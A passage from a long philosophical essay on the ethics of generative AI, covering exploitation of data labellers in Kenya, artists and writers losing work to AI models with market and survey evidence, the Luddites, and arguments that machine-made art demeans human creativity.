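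Whether this was low pay for Nairobi depends on which minimum wage it is compared with. In *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) put average pay at Sama's centre at $301 a month including benefits, and called it generous because it was about two and a half times the formal minimum wage. But Kenya has different minimums for different jobs. Over the usual 22 nine-hour shifts a month, $301 comes to $1.52 an hour, the same as the minimum Perrigo gives for a receptionist in Nairobi.

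For *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame and then worked a second job posing as an AI sex bot for lonely customers. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress, and could no longer be intimate with his wife. Koebler writes that labellers often earn a few dollars a day. American raters complain of low wages, unpaid training, waiting for tasks and no protection for mental health, according to the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, although they also value the flexibility.

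The lawsuits mostly concern Facebook moderators, who remove violent posts from a social network rather than train chatbots, but Sama employed many of them and the material is much the same. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports that one group is seeking about $28 million. CNN reported in December 2024 that a psychiatrist in an earlier Kenyan case had examined 144 former moderators and found severe post-traumatic stress disorder in 81% of them. They were all taking part in a lawsuit, so the figure can't show how common the disorder is among moderators generally, but it does make it hard to dismiss the workers' accounts as a few unlucky cases. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reports that the dispute over who is responsible for the harm was still going on in November 2026.

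Some rating has become well-paid professional work. As models improved, developers needed people who could tell whether a diagnosis or a legal brief was right. Mercor, a firm that recruits doctors, lawyers and bankers for this work, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned an average of more than $85 an hour. This shift does not help a labeller in Nairobi and may leave her with fewer tasks.

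### What exploitation is

To exploit someone, in the moral sense, is to take unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) contrasts this with a chess player who exploits a weak defence and wrongs nobody. An exploiter may threaten nobody and may even leave the victim better off. Exploitation therefore differs from harm, which leaves a person worse off than they would otherwise have been, and from coercion, which secures agreement by threatening to make a person worse off if they refuse, as when a gangster sells a shopkeeper "protection".

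The philosopher Alan Wertheimer drew attention to exploitation that benefits both sides. Suppose a man meets a hiker lost in the desert and charges her $1,000 for a bottle of water. She gladly pays, because otherwise she would die. The sale leaves her better off than no sale would, but it still seems exploitative because it leaves her worse off than a fair sale would.

The same comparison works for wages. Suppose a firm offers Grace $2 an hour to label text. Her only other job pays $1, and the firm could pay her up to $6 without losing money. Her work creates a gain of $5 an hour, of which she gets $1 and the firm gets $4. She is $1 an hour better off than if the firm had never come to Nairobi. If a fair wage splits the gain equally, it would be $3.50 an hour, and the firm underpays her by $1.50. But philosophers disagree about what makes a wage fair, and whether the firm underpays Grace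 depends on which account is right.

| What a fair wage is | Is $2 exploitative? |
|---|---|
| An equal share of the gain | Yes, because an equal share would be $3.50 |
| Enough to meet the worker's basic needs (Ruth Sample, Jeremy Snyder) | Only if Grace cannot live on $2 an hour |
| What a competitive market would pay without deception or undue pressure (Wertheimer) | Yes if rival firms would bid the wage up; no if so many people want the work that it would stay at $2 |
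| What she would earn if no earlier injustice had narrowed her options (Hillel Steiner) | Yes if injustice explains why her other job pays only $1 |

A rule requiring equal shares of the gain gives an absurd result in the desert case. If the hiker values her life at a million dollars, she gets 99.9% of the gain, so the rule implies that she exploited the man who sold her the water. A firm's ability to pay $6 is therefore not enough to prove exploitation, though it does matter, because nobody can reasonably blame a firm for failing to pay what it doesn't have.

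In the real case, Sama may not have had money to spare. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, recalls Sama saying in 2017 that donors had heavily subsidised it for eight years. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered premises, benefits and supervisors. The contracts were worth about $200,000, or 16,000 hours at that rate, so paying another $4 an hour would have cost OpenAI $64,000. When Perrigo's report appeared, OpenAI was discussing a $29 billion valuation with investors. OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling, but the price a client agrees to affects what its contractor can pay.

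### Better than nothing

The most serious defence of such firms is that their workers would be worse off if they stayed away. Wertheimer used the term "non-worseness claim" for the idea that a deal both sides accept and gain from cannot be morally worse than no deal, so long as the stronger party was free not to deal at all. He rejected the claim himself, but the philosopher Matt Zwolinski has used it to challenge critics of sweatshops. A company that hires only in California does nothing for Grace and avoids criticism, while one that hires her at $2 doubles her income and is criticised in TIME. It seems odd to condemn only the company that helped her, although one could also conclude that neglect is worse than we thought.

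Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, also argues from workers' choices against outsiders who would close such jobs, whether by law or by boycott:

1. Most sweatshop workers choose their jobs, though from very few options.
2. That is strong evidence that they prefer the job to the other options.
3. So taking the job away will probably harm them.
4. Their choice is also free enough that taking the job away would violate their autonomy.
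5. Other things being equal, it is wrong to harm people or violate their autonomy.
6. So, other things being equal, it is wrong to take these jobs away.

Zwolinski compares a kidnapper who lets his captive choose her dinner with one who serves whichever dish she turned down. Neither captive is free, but ignoring her choice wrongs her further. The argument depends on workers wanting to keep such jobs, and some labellers do. When Sama told the labellers on its OpenAI contract that it was ending the work to spare them distressing material, they answered that the work was how they provided for their families. They had been reading the material for months, so they knew what the work involved.

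Atkin and colleagues randomly assigned 1,115 young people who had applied to Sama's training course to receive training, training and a job referral to Sama, or neither. J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya* reports that about two and a half years later, those who got both were earning 37% more than the comparison group. Their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower, and they were more satisfied with their lives. Training without the referral brought no such gains. But the jobs involved tasks like tagging images, and the study ended in 2020, before Sama's staff began reading abusive text for OpenAI. The study is good evidence that ordinary labelling was better than the alternatives, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of reading abusive text.

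### Replies to the non-worseness claim

The claim does not apply when the work injures people. Grace gains $9 a shift from the better wage, but if the job also gives her insomnia and post-traumatic stress, she would probably have been better off if the firm had stayed in California. Her choice to take the job is weak evidence that it benefits her if nobody told her what she would be reading, or if non-disclosure agreements kept former workers from warning her.

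Ordinary underpaid labelling is harder to condemn. An essay in Noema explains why three common beliefs cannot all be true: the firm may decline to hire Grace, hiring her at $2 is wrong, and the non-worseness claim is correct. A critic could reject the first belief, but then any company able to open an office in Nairobi might have a duty to do so. Rejecting the non-worseness claim is more plausible.

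The philosopher Joe Horton imagines that a building is about to collapse on two children, and you can save them only by letting it crush your arms. You may stay outside, since nobody has to make that sacrifice. But if you do go in, it would be wrong to save only one child when you could save both without further harm to yourself. So an act can be wrong even though it does more good than a permissible alternative. The parallel with wages is imperfect, because saving the second child requires no further sacrifice and raising Grace's pay does. Still, the firm would make $2.50 an hour from her work at a wage of $3.50, so it can hardly claim that fairness demands a great sacrifice.

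Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, defends what he calls the Reasonable View, that an employer may act wrongly by offering such a wage even though outsiders should not prevent the deal. *The Ethics of Sweatshops and the Dangers of Theoretical Oversimplification* states the general idea: "It is sometimes right to let others do wrong." Zwolinski's six steps are compatible with this view because they support only the conclusion that outsiders should leave the jobs alone. He says they do not show that the employer's conduct is even permissible.

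Defenders of the firm can also appeal to consent. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that in many standard cases the worker's consent is valid, so the deal is not wrong. Valid consent answers the charge that the firm forced Grace to work, but it may not answer a complaint about her share, since the hiker also knew exactly what she was agreeing to.

### "AI colonialism"

Some critics think that arguing over individual wages misses a larger pattern, which the political scientist Salvador Regilme calls "AI colonialism". In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, de Fine Licht (2025) summarises the idea as poorer countries supplying undervalued labour and bearing the social and environmental harm of AI, while richer ones accumulate the wealth and the technology. Regilme coins the terms "necroexportation" (from the Greek word for a corpse) for shifting environmental and labour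 harms onto marginalised people, and "necrostratification" for systematically worsening AI workers' prospects in life. He thinks this erodes human rights as well as distributing money unfairly.

Workers have made the comparison with colonialism too. At an event held by Kenya's Data Labelers Association in early 2026, a speaker named Angela recalled the Imperial British East Africa Company, which governed the region before the British state took over. "Literally, we are working under a company," she said.

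The differences are considerable. The colonial company ruled by force, whereas a labeller can resign and Kenya's parliament can regulate her employer. The randomised study found that jobs at Sama improved people's prospects, which also counts against necrostratification as a general description. The comparison is more accurate on who makes the decisions. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that more than a thousand people lost their jobs because of one decision by Meta in April 2026. History also matters directly if Steiner is right about exploitation. If colonial rule is part of the reason Grace's other job pays only $1, a firm that profits from her lack of options exploits her even if it pays the market wage.

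### Whether refusing the product helps

If enough people gave up chatbots for these workers' sake, the workers could end up worse off. When Sama dropped OpenAI in 2022, most of the team moved to work without their $70 monthly bonus, and others lost their jobs. Four employees said managers blamed bad publicity about Sama's work for Facebook, but Sama said OpenAI had asked for illegal images. In November 2026, Perrigo reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the firm was winding down. Vota points out that the randomised study followed people who left Sama one at a time. Nobody has measured what happens when 1,108 people with the same skills start looking for work in the same month.

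However, none of these losses came from a consumer boycott, and one person's refusal to use AI will not close an office in Nairobi. De Fine Licht similarly argues that restricting AI on one campus need not reduce the electricity used for training, because developers build general-purpose models for everyone. Whether a user still shares in the wrong is a separate question.

Organised pressure has a better record. In a 2010 study of Indonesian factories, the economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse found that campaigns against Nike, Adidas and Reebok raised wages substantially without significant job losses, although some smaller plants closed. Those campaigns demanded better terms from companies that wanted to keep their customers, and people who would refuse generative AI on any terms have less leverage.

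Workers' organisations also want better terms. Koebler reports that the Data Labelers Association is fighting for higher pay, better benefits and mental health care, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. These demands do not include a call for the public to stop using AI. Mathenge, in *Data Workers Organizing*, documents how conditions at Sama led workers to form the African Content Moderators Union in 2023.

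The main difficulty for data workers who organise is that a client can take its work elsewhere. Daniel Motaung tried to unionise Sama's Facebook moderators in 2019, and in his dismissal letter Sama told him that he had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. A union that can bargain only with the contractor has little power over the company that pays the contractor. This is why The Cairo Review's *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026) calls for multinationals themselves to be held responsible for data workers' wellbeing. Customers can press for that without giving up the product, though companies may take them more seriously if they are prepared to leave.

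## Artists and writers who lose work to the models

Illustrators, translators and novelists complain that the finished models take their jobs away, whereas data labellers mostly want to keep their jobs on better terms. Goetze's *AI Art is Theft* cites Jeffrey Katzenberg, a founder of DreamWorks Animation, who said that AI might soon replace up to 90% of jobs in animation. Jason Allen, who won the Colorado prize with his Midjourney picture, told a reporter, "Art is dead, dude." But people have always lost work to machines and competitors, so critics have to explain why these losses are more than bad luck.

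### Harm without wrong

Harming someone means leaving them worse off, while wronging them means violating their rights. A neighbour who borrows your car overnight without asking and returns it with a full tank wrongs you without harming you. A baker who opens across the road from your bakery and sells better bread than you do harms you, and may ruin you, but doesn't wrong you, because you had no right to your customers' money. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people who lose out in crowded professions have no right to be spared the loss unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery.

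An illustrator who loses clients to an image generator therefore needs a further premise. The whole argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Clients and readers now get from generative AI some of what they used to buy from artists and writers.
2. Artists and writers lose work and income as a result.
3. Something about this competition makes the loss a wrong as well as a harm.
4. So somebody wrongs the artists and writers who lose.

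People fill in the third step in several ways. Many say that developers built the rival from the work of the people it displaces. Suppose an apprentice learns joinery at his master's bench and then opens a shop next door. Most of us would not blame him, but we would if he had secretly photocopied the master's designs before leaving. This premise depends on the argument that training was theft. If that argument succeeds, displacement makes the theft worse, just as it is worse to steal a ladder from a window cleaner than from someone who never uses it. If it fails, the illustrator has only lost work to a very good competitor.

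Others say that the lost work is among the most valuable that people do, a thought Goetze takes from the philosopher John Danaher. Machines used to replace people mainly in dull, dirty and dangerous jobs, which it was arguably unfair to make anyone do for a living. Danaher worries that automation is now reaching the activities that give many lives their meaning, including moral reasoning, discovery and art. This explains why the loss matters so much, but not who did wrong. A violinist whose arthritis ends her career loses something just as valuable, and nobody has wronged her. People can also lose commissions and keep the activity, since plenty still paint although photographers took over most of the portrait trade. But they have less time for it without the income, and a novelist who has to drive a van all week can write only on Sundays. Danaher proposes preparing for a society in which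 people merge with computers or retreat to virtual worlds, rather than refusing the technology. Goetze replies that this overlooks what people could do now, including resisting the companies together.

A third version of the objection is about who gains. The 2023 open letter excerpted in ArtDependence's *Restrict AI Illustration from Publishing* accuses Silicon Valley of "betting against the wages of living, breathing artists" while AI companies make fortunes. This may well be an unfair division of the gains, but a call-centre worker who lost their job to AI could make the same complaint, and a government could address both complaints by taxing the companies.

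The last version of the objection is that nobody offered help to the people who lost work. When a change benefits most people and ruins a few, it seems unfair to leave those few to bear the losses alone. From 1962 the United States offered retraining and income support to workers who lost their jobs to imports, although hardly anyone thought foreign factories had wronged them by selling cheaper goods. Illustrators can reasonably ask for something similar. This complaint is mainly against governments, and it gives little reason to think that using an image generator is wrong in itself.

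### How much work they have lost

Online freelance marketplaces provide some of the best evidence because they record every job that clients post. Researchers compare how posts for work exposed to AI and posts for other work changed over the same months after a model's release, which removes the effect of, say, a recession that hits both. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports that Demirci and colleagues did this on a leading platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs that were easy to automate had fallen by 21% relative to more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived.

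The average freelancer seems to have lost less. Xiang Hui and colleagues found about 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings in the exposed occupations. Top-rated freelancers fared no better than the rest and may have been hit hardest, according to *From Producing to Validating* (2026). *AI and jobs* (2025), a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, puts the fall in demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, at 20% to 50%. Many of these measurements concern the first models, so they probably understate the effect of current ones.

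The evidence on image work conflicts. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) cites a study of Upwork that found fewer job posts for text and coding but no fall for image work. This is unsurprising, because the study tracked the arrival of ChatGPT, which could not generate images at the time. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) poses a greater problem for the objection. It compares the markets for anime pictures and wallpapers after an anime image model leaked. Prices fell, but human artists received more orders and more revenue.

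Later studies are less encouraging. Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that AI-generated images crowded out other images in a large stock-image marketplace, although quality and variety rose. Kim and colleagues (2026) found that image generators had reduced the output of established artists who draw in anime and manga styles. Perhaps cheap early tools brought artists more customers until the tools improved enough for customers to do without artists, but nobody has shown this.

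Two studies of ebooks sold on Amazon also seem to disagree. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* that the number of new titles each month nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025. More than half of the 2025 releases contained text that a detection program attributed to AI. Most of those books had few readers, and authors who were already publishing before ChatGPT released more books after 2023. Reimers and Waldfogel measured releases and ratings rather than income, so these authors may have earned less even though they published more.

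*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses daily sales figures and the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels. It counts a book as substantially AI-written if a detector flagged more than a quarter of the text. Such books rose from almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 to about 20% by the middle of 2026. The number of titles selling in a given quarter grew 19-fold, while revenue grew only ninefold. Both multiples are large partly because the sample contains only books published since January 2023 and so started from almost nothing.

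A better comparison uses each book's revenue up to 90 days after release. Among books with no detectable AI text, 2025 releases earned less than 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI text arrived latest and was least common. Revenue there rose by 35%. The writers who sued in *Kadrey v. Meta* had no evidence of this kind. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that their comparisons are observational, and readers' tastes may have changed for other reasons.

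Sales figures also don't show which readers have stopped buying because they generate their own stories. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that over a third involved generating fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica, and that heavy users dominated. Some of those users might otherwise have bought novels, but others probably wanted something novelists weren't selling.

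Surveys of artists and writers give a gloomier picture than most of the market data. In a January 2024 survey of about 800 people by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. In a 2025 survey by researchers at Cambridge, 39% of 258 British novelists said it had already reduced their income. People who have lost work have more reason to answer such surveys, and illustrators seldom learn why a client stopped hiring them. Writers are divided about using the tools. Reimers and Waldfogel cite an April 2025 survey of 1,229 mostly self-published authors, in which 45% used AI for their work and 48% neither used it nor planned to. More than three quarters of the non-users thought it unethical.

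The most widely repeated figures are forecasts. CISAC, the international confederation of the societies that collect royalties for authors and composers, commissioned a study from a consulting firm, which used market data and interviews with people in the industry. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI* (2024) puts 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue at risk by 2028. The figure is 56% for people who translate films for dubbing and subtitles. UN News (2026) reports a UNESCO projection with the same 24% and 21%, so it may be the same forecast.

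Royalty collections rose by 6.6% in 2024 to a record of nearly €14 billion, according to CISAC's *Global Collections Report 2025* (2025). Schlinger (2026), in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*, reports a further rise of about 11%, helped by an exceptional boost from the body that collects American streaming royalties. The losses forecast for 2028 are not yet visible in these totals, though the totals can grow while many individual composers lose work.

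### A blind test of imitation

A model can replace a writer only if readers will accept its work instead of hers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested whether readers would. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 a passage to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each passage of up to 450 words, a writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of what should happen, and had no time limit.

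ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini received the same instructions. For 30 of the living authors, the researchers also bought each author's complete works and used them to further train (fine-tune) a separate copy of ChatGPT. They did not train it on the original passages that the writers and models had to emulate. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages in pairs without knowing which was which, and no writer judged her own work. The table shows the share of comparisons in which readers chose the model's passage, calculated from the reported odds.

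| Model | Writers, on style | Writers, on quality | General readers, on style | General readers, on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given instructions and samples only | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned on the author's books | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text with it cost a median of $81 per author. The writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, though the $81 does not include the editing needed to turn raw text into a novel. If readers like the cheaper product at least as much, many will probably switch to it.

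The experiment also strengthens the premise that the model competing with an author came from her own work. The writers preferred human passages until the model had trained on the author's books, and then they preferred the model's. An author could therefore say that her own novels made the model good enough to replace her. Chakrabarty and colleagues do not think competition alone infringes copyright. A thousand people who write romances after reading Barbara Cartland compete with her lawfully. The legal complaint is about the copying that makes a model possible.

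But the model beat people imitating Han Kang, and nobody was asked to choose between its writing and her own novels. Many people also buy a Rushdie novel because Rushdie wrote it. The result is most worrying for people whose job is to write in someone else's manner, such as ghostwriters, copywriters and writers of long-running series. The passages were short, and readers did not know which were AI-generated. The models in the experiment date from 2024, so current ones probably imitate better. *StoryScope* (2026) compared human and AI stories written from 10,272 prompts and found that software could tell them apart by their narrative choices alone, even after editing had removed differences of style, though that doesn't show that readers notice or care.

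*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes how the writers reacted to learning that they had preferred the AI's work. Many decided that the worth of writing lay in the process and the intention rather than the result. They may be right, but clients who commission routine copy pay for the result.

### The Luddites

People who refuse AI are often called Luddites, and some accept the name. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. They had no general objection to machinery. The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire made stockings on the stocking frame, a machine invented in 1589 that their families had used for generations. They objected to employers who used it to make "cut-ups", cheap stockings that were sewn from pieces of wide cloth and soon fell apart. They also objected to employers who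 hired people without an apprenticeship or paid less than the customary rate. They often smashed the frames of such employers and left others alone. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot".

The croppers of Yorkshire, who finished woollen cloth by hand, opposed particular machines because the machines needed far fewer workers. In 1812 a letter to one mill owner demanded a law against all machinery "hurtful to Commonality". The croppers had tried lawful means first, but in 1809 Parliament repealed the old statutes they relied on. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a hanging offence, and the House of Lords rejected a bill to regulate the knitters' trade.

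The closest parallel is the knitters' complaint about cut-ups, shoddy stockings that passed for honest ones and ruined the trade's reputation. None of the 14,419 novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied disclosed whether it contained AI text. If a reader would have chosen a human author had she known a novel contained AI text, the human author lost that sale through concealment, and Mill's exception for fraud applies. Authors have this grievance even if training the models was blameless, and honest labels would answer it. Hollywood's screenwriters also resemble the knitters, since they went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios may use AI without demanding its abolition.

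The comparison is weaker in other respects. Illustrators have a complaint that the knitters lacked, because models are trained on illustrators' pictures, whereas the wide frames were not made from the knitters' stockings. The knitters knew their employers and could put pressure on them, while a freelance illustrator may have a hundred clients who never speak to each other. The knitters could also disable a frame by breaking it, but anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it. Some artists treat their pictures with Glaze, a program designed to interfere with how models process them. It may protect an artist's style, but she could still lose her job to a generator trained on other people's pictures.

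### What other people gain

Many people who use image generators would never have hired an illustrator, so no artist loses a commission when they make a picture. This is a good reply to the claim that every AI picture takes work from an artist, but it does not apply to a magazine that used to pay an illustrator and has stopped. Cheaper art also benefits people who could not afford it before, and beginners who could not otherwise have finished a book. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that in 2025 AI books raised consumer surplus, the value that buyers get beyond what they pay, by about 7%. A later version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), calls the gain only modest.

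Defenders also expect new kinds of creative work. When photography was new, the poet Charles Baudelaire called it art's "most mortal enemy", but it became an art and employed a great many people. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues already see a sign of something similar in the growing demand for AI-specific tasks on freelance platforms. But the people who get the new jobs may not be those who lost the old ones. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes research by Teutloff and colleagues, who found that where AI complements human work, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. A novice illustrator who cannot get small commissions may never gain the skills that clients still want.

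Freelancers can also use the models themselves, as *Using the Tool That Replaces You* describes in Bangladesh, but their clients can use the same models instead of hiring them. *From Producing to Validating* warns of a trap in which freelancers short of money rely on AI instead of learning their craft deeply, and so become even easier to replace.

Another reply is that AI has not caused mass unemployment. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found effects smaller than 1% in Denmark, although American companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds by 13%. The Danish figure is good evidence against predictions of mass unemployment, but a small national effect is compatible with heavy losses among translators. The United States has fewer than 100,000 translators and interpreters, so if half of them lost their jobs, national employment would fall by about 0.03%.

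Critics of refusal would rather compensate people who lose work than give up the technology. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, points out that licensing fees go to rightsholders, who are not necessarily the creators, and describes proposals for a levy on AI instead. Direct income support is more promising. In a pilot that began in 2022, Ireland paid 2,000 artists and arts workers €325 a week, for reasons unrelated to AI. A similar scheme would do much to answer the complaints about who gains and about the lack of help. It would also answer part of Danaher's worry, because it would give artists time to make things.

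But compensation is a job for governments, and an editor who needs a cover picture by Friday can't wait for them to act. If she normally hires an illustrator, her choice decides whether a particular person gets paid this week, which is seldom true of someone who asks a chatbot a question. Using an image generator instead probably wrongs nobody, just as hiring a cheaper illustrator would wrong nobody, unless the generator's makers stole the pictures they used. She still has a reason to hire the illustrator, though other considerations can outweigh it, and the reason is stronger if that illustrator has drawn her covers for ten years.

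## Whether machine-made art demeans human creative work

Some people would object to machine-made art even if the image generator had been trained only on pictures bought from willing artists at a good price, and no illustrator had ever lost a commission to it. In *Issue #218* of the newsletter in which he answers readers' letters (Cave, 2023), the singer Nick Cave replied to a fan who had sent him lyrics that ChatGPT had written in his style. He called them "a grotesque mockery of what it is to be human", and his complaint had nothing to do with money.

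People who feel as Cave did often say that machine-made art offends human dignity, but they can mean at least four things. Some think that making something with effort is valuable in itself. Others think that art is a message from a person, so a work that nobody meant is empty. Others believe that a work carries its maker's personality, which nobody else should counterfeit. Still others feel insulted that companies treat human expression as raw material. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest, and they don't all lead to the same conclusion.

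None of them depends on saying that AI images aren't art. Goetze, in *AI Art is Theft*, calls such claims "delegitimizing arguments" and warns against them, because critics have so often made them about new art forms and later looked foolish. One critic thought half-made wallpaper more finished than a Monet. Another wrote in 1865 that photography was not fine art because a labour of love needs something beyond "mere mechanism". Goetze also suggests that artists may find these arguments convincing because they fear for their incomes. Deciding whether a generated picture is art also settles very little, because it doesn't show whether the picture has wronged anybody.

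### The value of making something yourself

The philosopher Gwen Bradford holds that an achievement consists of a difficult process and a product that the person brings about competently. Her account leads fairly naturally to an argument against machine-made art.

1. Doing something difficult, and doing it well, is valuable apart from whatever it produces.
2. Someone who has a model make a picture or a song does very little that is difficult.
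3. So she misses something valuable, even if the result is as good as anything she could have made.

Goetze asks whether entering a Midjourney picture in an art competition is like racing in a low-drag swimsuit or like taking a bus to the end of a marathon. The bus passenger reaches the same finish line as the runners and has achieved nothing, but she wrongs nobody unless she claims a medal.

Cave makes the stronger claim that songs "arise out of suffering". A songwriter struggles against her own limits and sometimes gets past them, and listeners recognise their own struggle in the result. ChatGPT, he argues, has endured nothing and so has nothing to get past. Cave allows that a program might one day write a song that seems, on the surface, just like an original, so better models would not answer his objection. In a later letter, quoted in Futurism's *It Is Happening Again*, he complained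 that ChatGPT "rejects any notions of creative struggle". Yet a song can come without struggle and be no less admired for it. Paul McCartney woke up one morning with the tune of "Yesterday" in his head, and it came so easily that he spent weeks asking people whether he had stolen it.

The argument from achievement gives a songwriter a reason to write her own songs, but it gives her neighbour, who wants a silly song for a birthday party that afternoon, hardly any reason not to use a generator. We all pass up nearly every achievement open to us, and doing so doesn't insult the people who pursue them, just as buying bread doesn't insult bakers. To support a general objection, the argument would have to show that generators take achievement away from people who still want it.

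Chess is a useful comparison because computers have beaten the best players since Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?* (Aylsworth and Castro, 2024) points out that players now routinely study with programs, that this has produced new openings, and that today's champions may be the strongest ever. Winning against another person is as hard as it was. Go, which computers mastered later, is a less encouraging case. Although the game itself had not changed, Lee Sedol retired three years after losing to the program AlphaGo in 2016, giving as one reason that AI was an opponent nobody could defeat.

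Chess tournament organisers search players for hidden phones and punish anyone who gets help from a program, so a grandmaster's win still counts as her own. Novelists face no equivalent checks, and self-published novels that contain AI text usually carry no disclosure. Human achievement can evidently survive better machines where people keep human and machine work separate. This is a good argument for labelling AI work, but a weaker one for refusing to use AI.

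Some writers argue that devaluing human work also devalues people. In Front Porch Republic's *Contra Machinam*, the theologian Andrew Mercer writes that using AI "degrades the value of human work and so of humans themselves". He gives the example of farming, where machines have raised the standard so far that what one person can produce unaided now counts for almost nothing. He is right about the price of unaided work. But that degrades people only if their worth depends on what they can produce, and Christians have particular reason to deny that it does. *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, bases a person's worth on being created in the image of God, not on skill or success. Mercer may mean only that the people who sell AI regard the rest of us as inadequate without it. Some of them probably do, but someone can use a chatbot without sharing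 their opinion.

### What students owe themselves

The philosophers Aylsworth and Castro make a more careful argument about a narrower case. They ask why undergraduates should write their own humanities papers, meaning papers in which they weigh reasons for and against an important claim, such as that eating meat is wrong.

They first reject several familiar answers. Using a chatbot may be cheating, but not if the professor allows it. The student may lose a skill, but people often lose skills without harm. Few of us can change a typewriter ribbon, and passengers manage well with drivers who have not memorised London's 25,000 streets. Teachers say that writing is thinking, but counting the blades of grass on a lawn takes some thought too, and nobody has a duty to do it. They are looking instead for a capacity whose value nobody can sensibly deny.

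Aylsworth and Castro find it in what Immanuel Kant called humanity, the capacity to set ends for oneself and pursue them. Anyone who argues that this capacity is worthless is already relying on it. Kant held that we must respect it in ourselves as well as in other people.

1. You have a duty to cultivate your humanity.
2. If you have a duty to cultivate something, and a good and unique opportunity to do so comes along, you ought to take it unless you have a good reason not to.
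3. Writing your own humanities papers is such an opportunity.
4. So you ought to write your own humanities papers.

The student is at an age when she has to decide what to care about, and she has an expert who will read her reasoning and tell her where it fails. The philosopher David Velleman gives the example of a man who swims twice a week to keep fit. One morning the pool is open, he is awake and has nothing better to do, but he doesn't feel like going. If that keeps him at home, he was never really committed to swimming.

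They acknowledge that the argument has limits. Kant called such duties imperfect, meaning that they leave some freedom about when and how to fulfil them, and a student whose mother has just died has a good reason to pass up the opportunity. The argument also holds only if the assignment is worth doing and the teacher reads the work properly. It does not apply to experts, since the chess champions who improve by using programs first learned to play without them. It does not apply to dull paperwork either, so a professor who has ChatGPT write up her travel expenses neglects no duty.

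Whether anyone can owe a duty to herself is an old puzzle. If you owe me ten pounds, I can release you from the debt. So if I owe something to myself, it seems I can release myself too, which would mean I was never bound. Aylsworth and Castro mention Paul Schofield's reply that the person I wrong is my future self, who isn't around yet to release me. That works well for a student who will later regret her choice, but less well for one who won't.

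The premise about a unique opportunity is also open to doubt. It is hard to believe that a student who writes ten papers herself and has a chatbot write the eleventh has shown contempt for her own reason. Aylsworth and Castro accept that oral exams or discussions could serve the same purpose as papers. If so, a student who spends an hour arguing with a chatbot about Peter Singer, and changes her mind twice, may be doing much of what they want. She owes it to herself to think, and writing is one good way to make sure she does.

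The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), an interview published by Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, he says everyone should be wary of a technology built on "environmental destruction, labor exploitation, and IP theft". He says students should be especially careful because, even if those problems were "magically resolved", using it would defeat the purpose of education. He compares this to bringing a forklift into the weight room. This is an objection in principle, but only to students' use of the technology.

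Pope Leo XIV gives the duty a religious basis. In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (2026), his message for the Church's World Day of Social Communications, he says that surrendering our imagination to machines "would mean burying the talents we have been given". He is alluding to the parable of a servant who hides his master's money in the ground instead of putting it to use. On this view our talents are a gift from God, so we can't release ourselves from the duty to use them. That solves the puzzle about self-release, but only for people who believe in God. Leo stops short of refusing AI, saying that the task is "not to stop digital innovation" but to guide it. He asks for clear labels on AI content and protection for the authorship of journalists and other creators.

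### Choices and intentions

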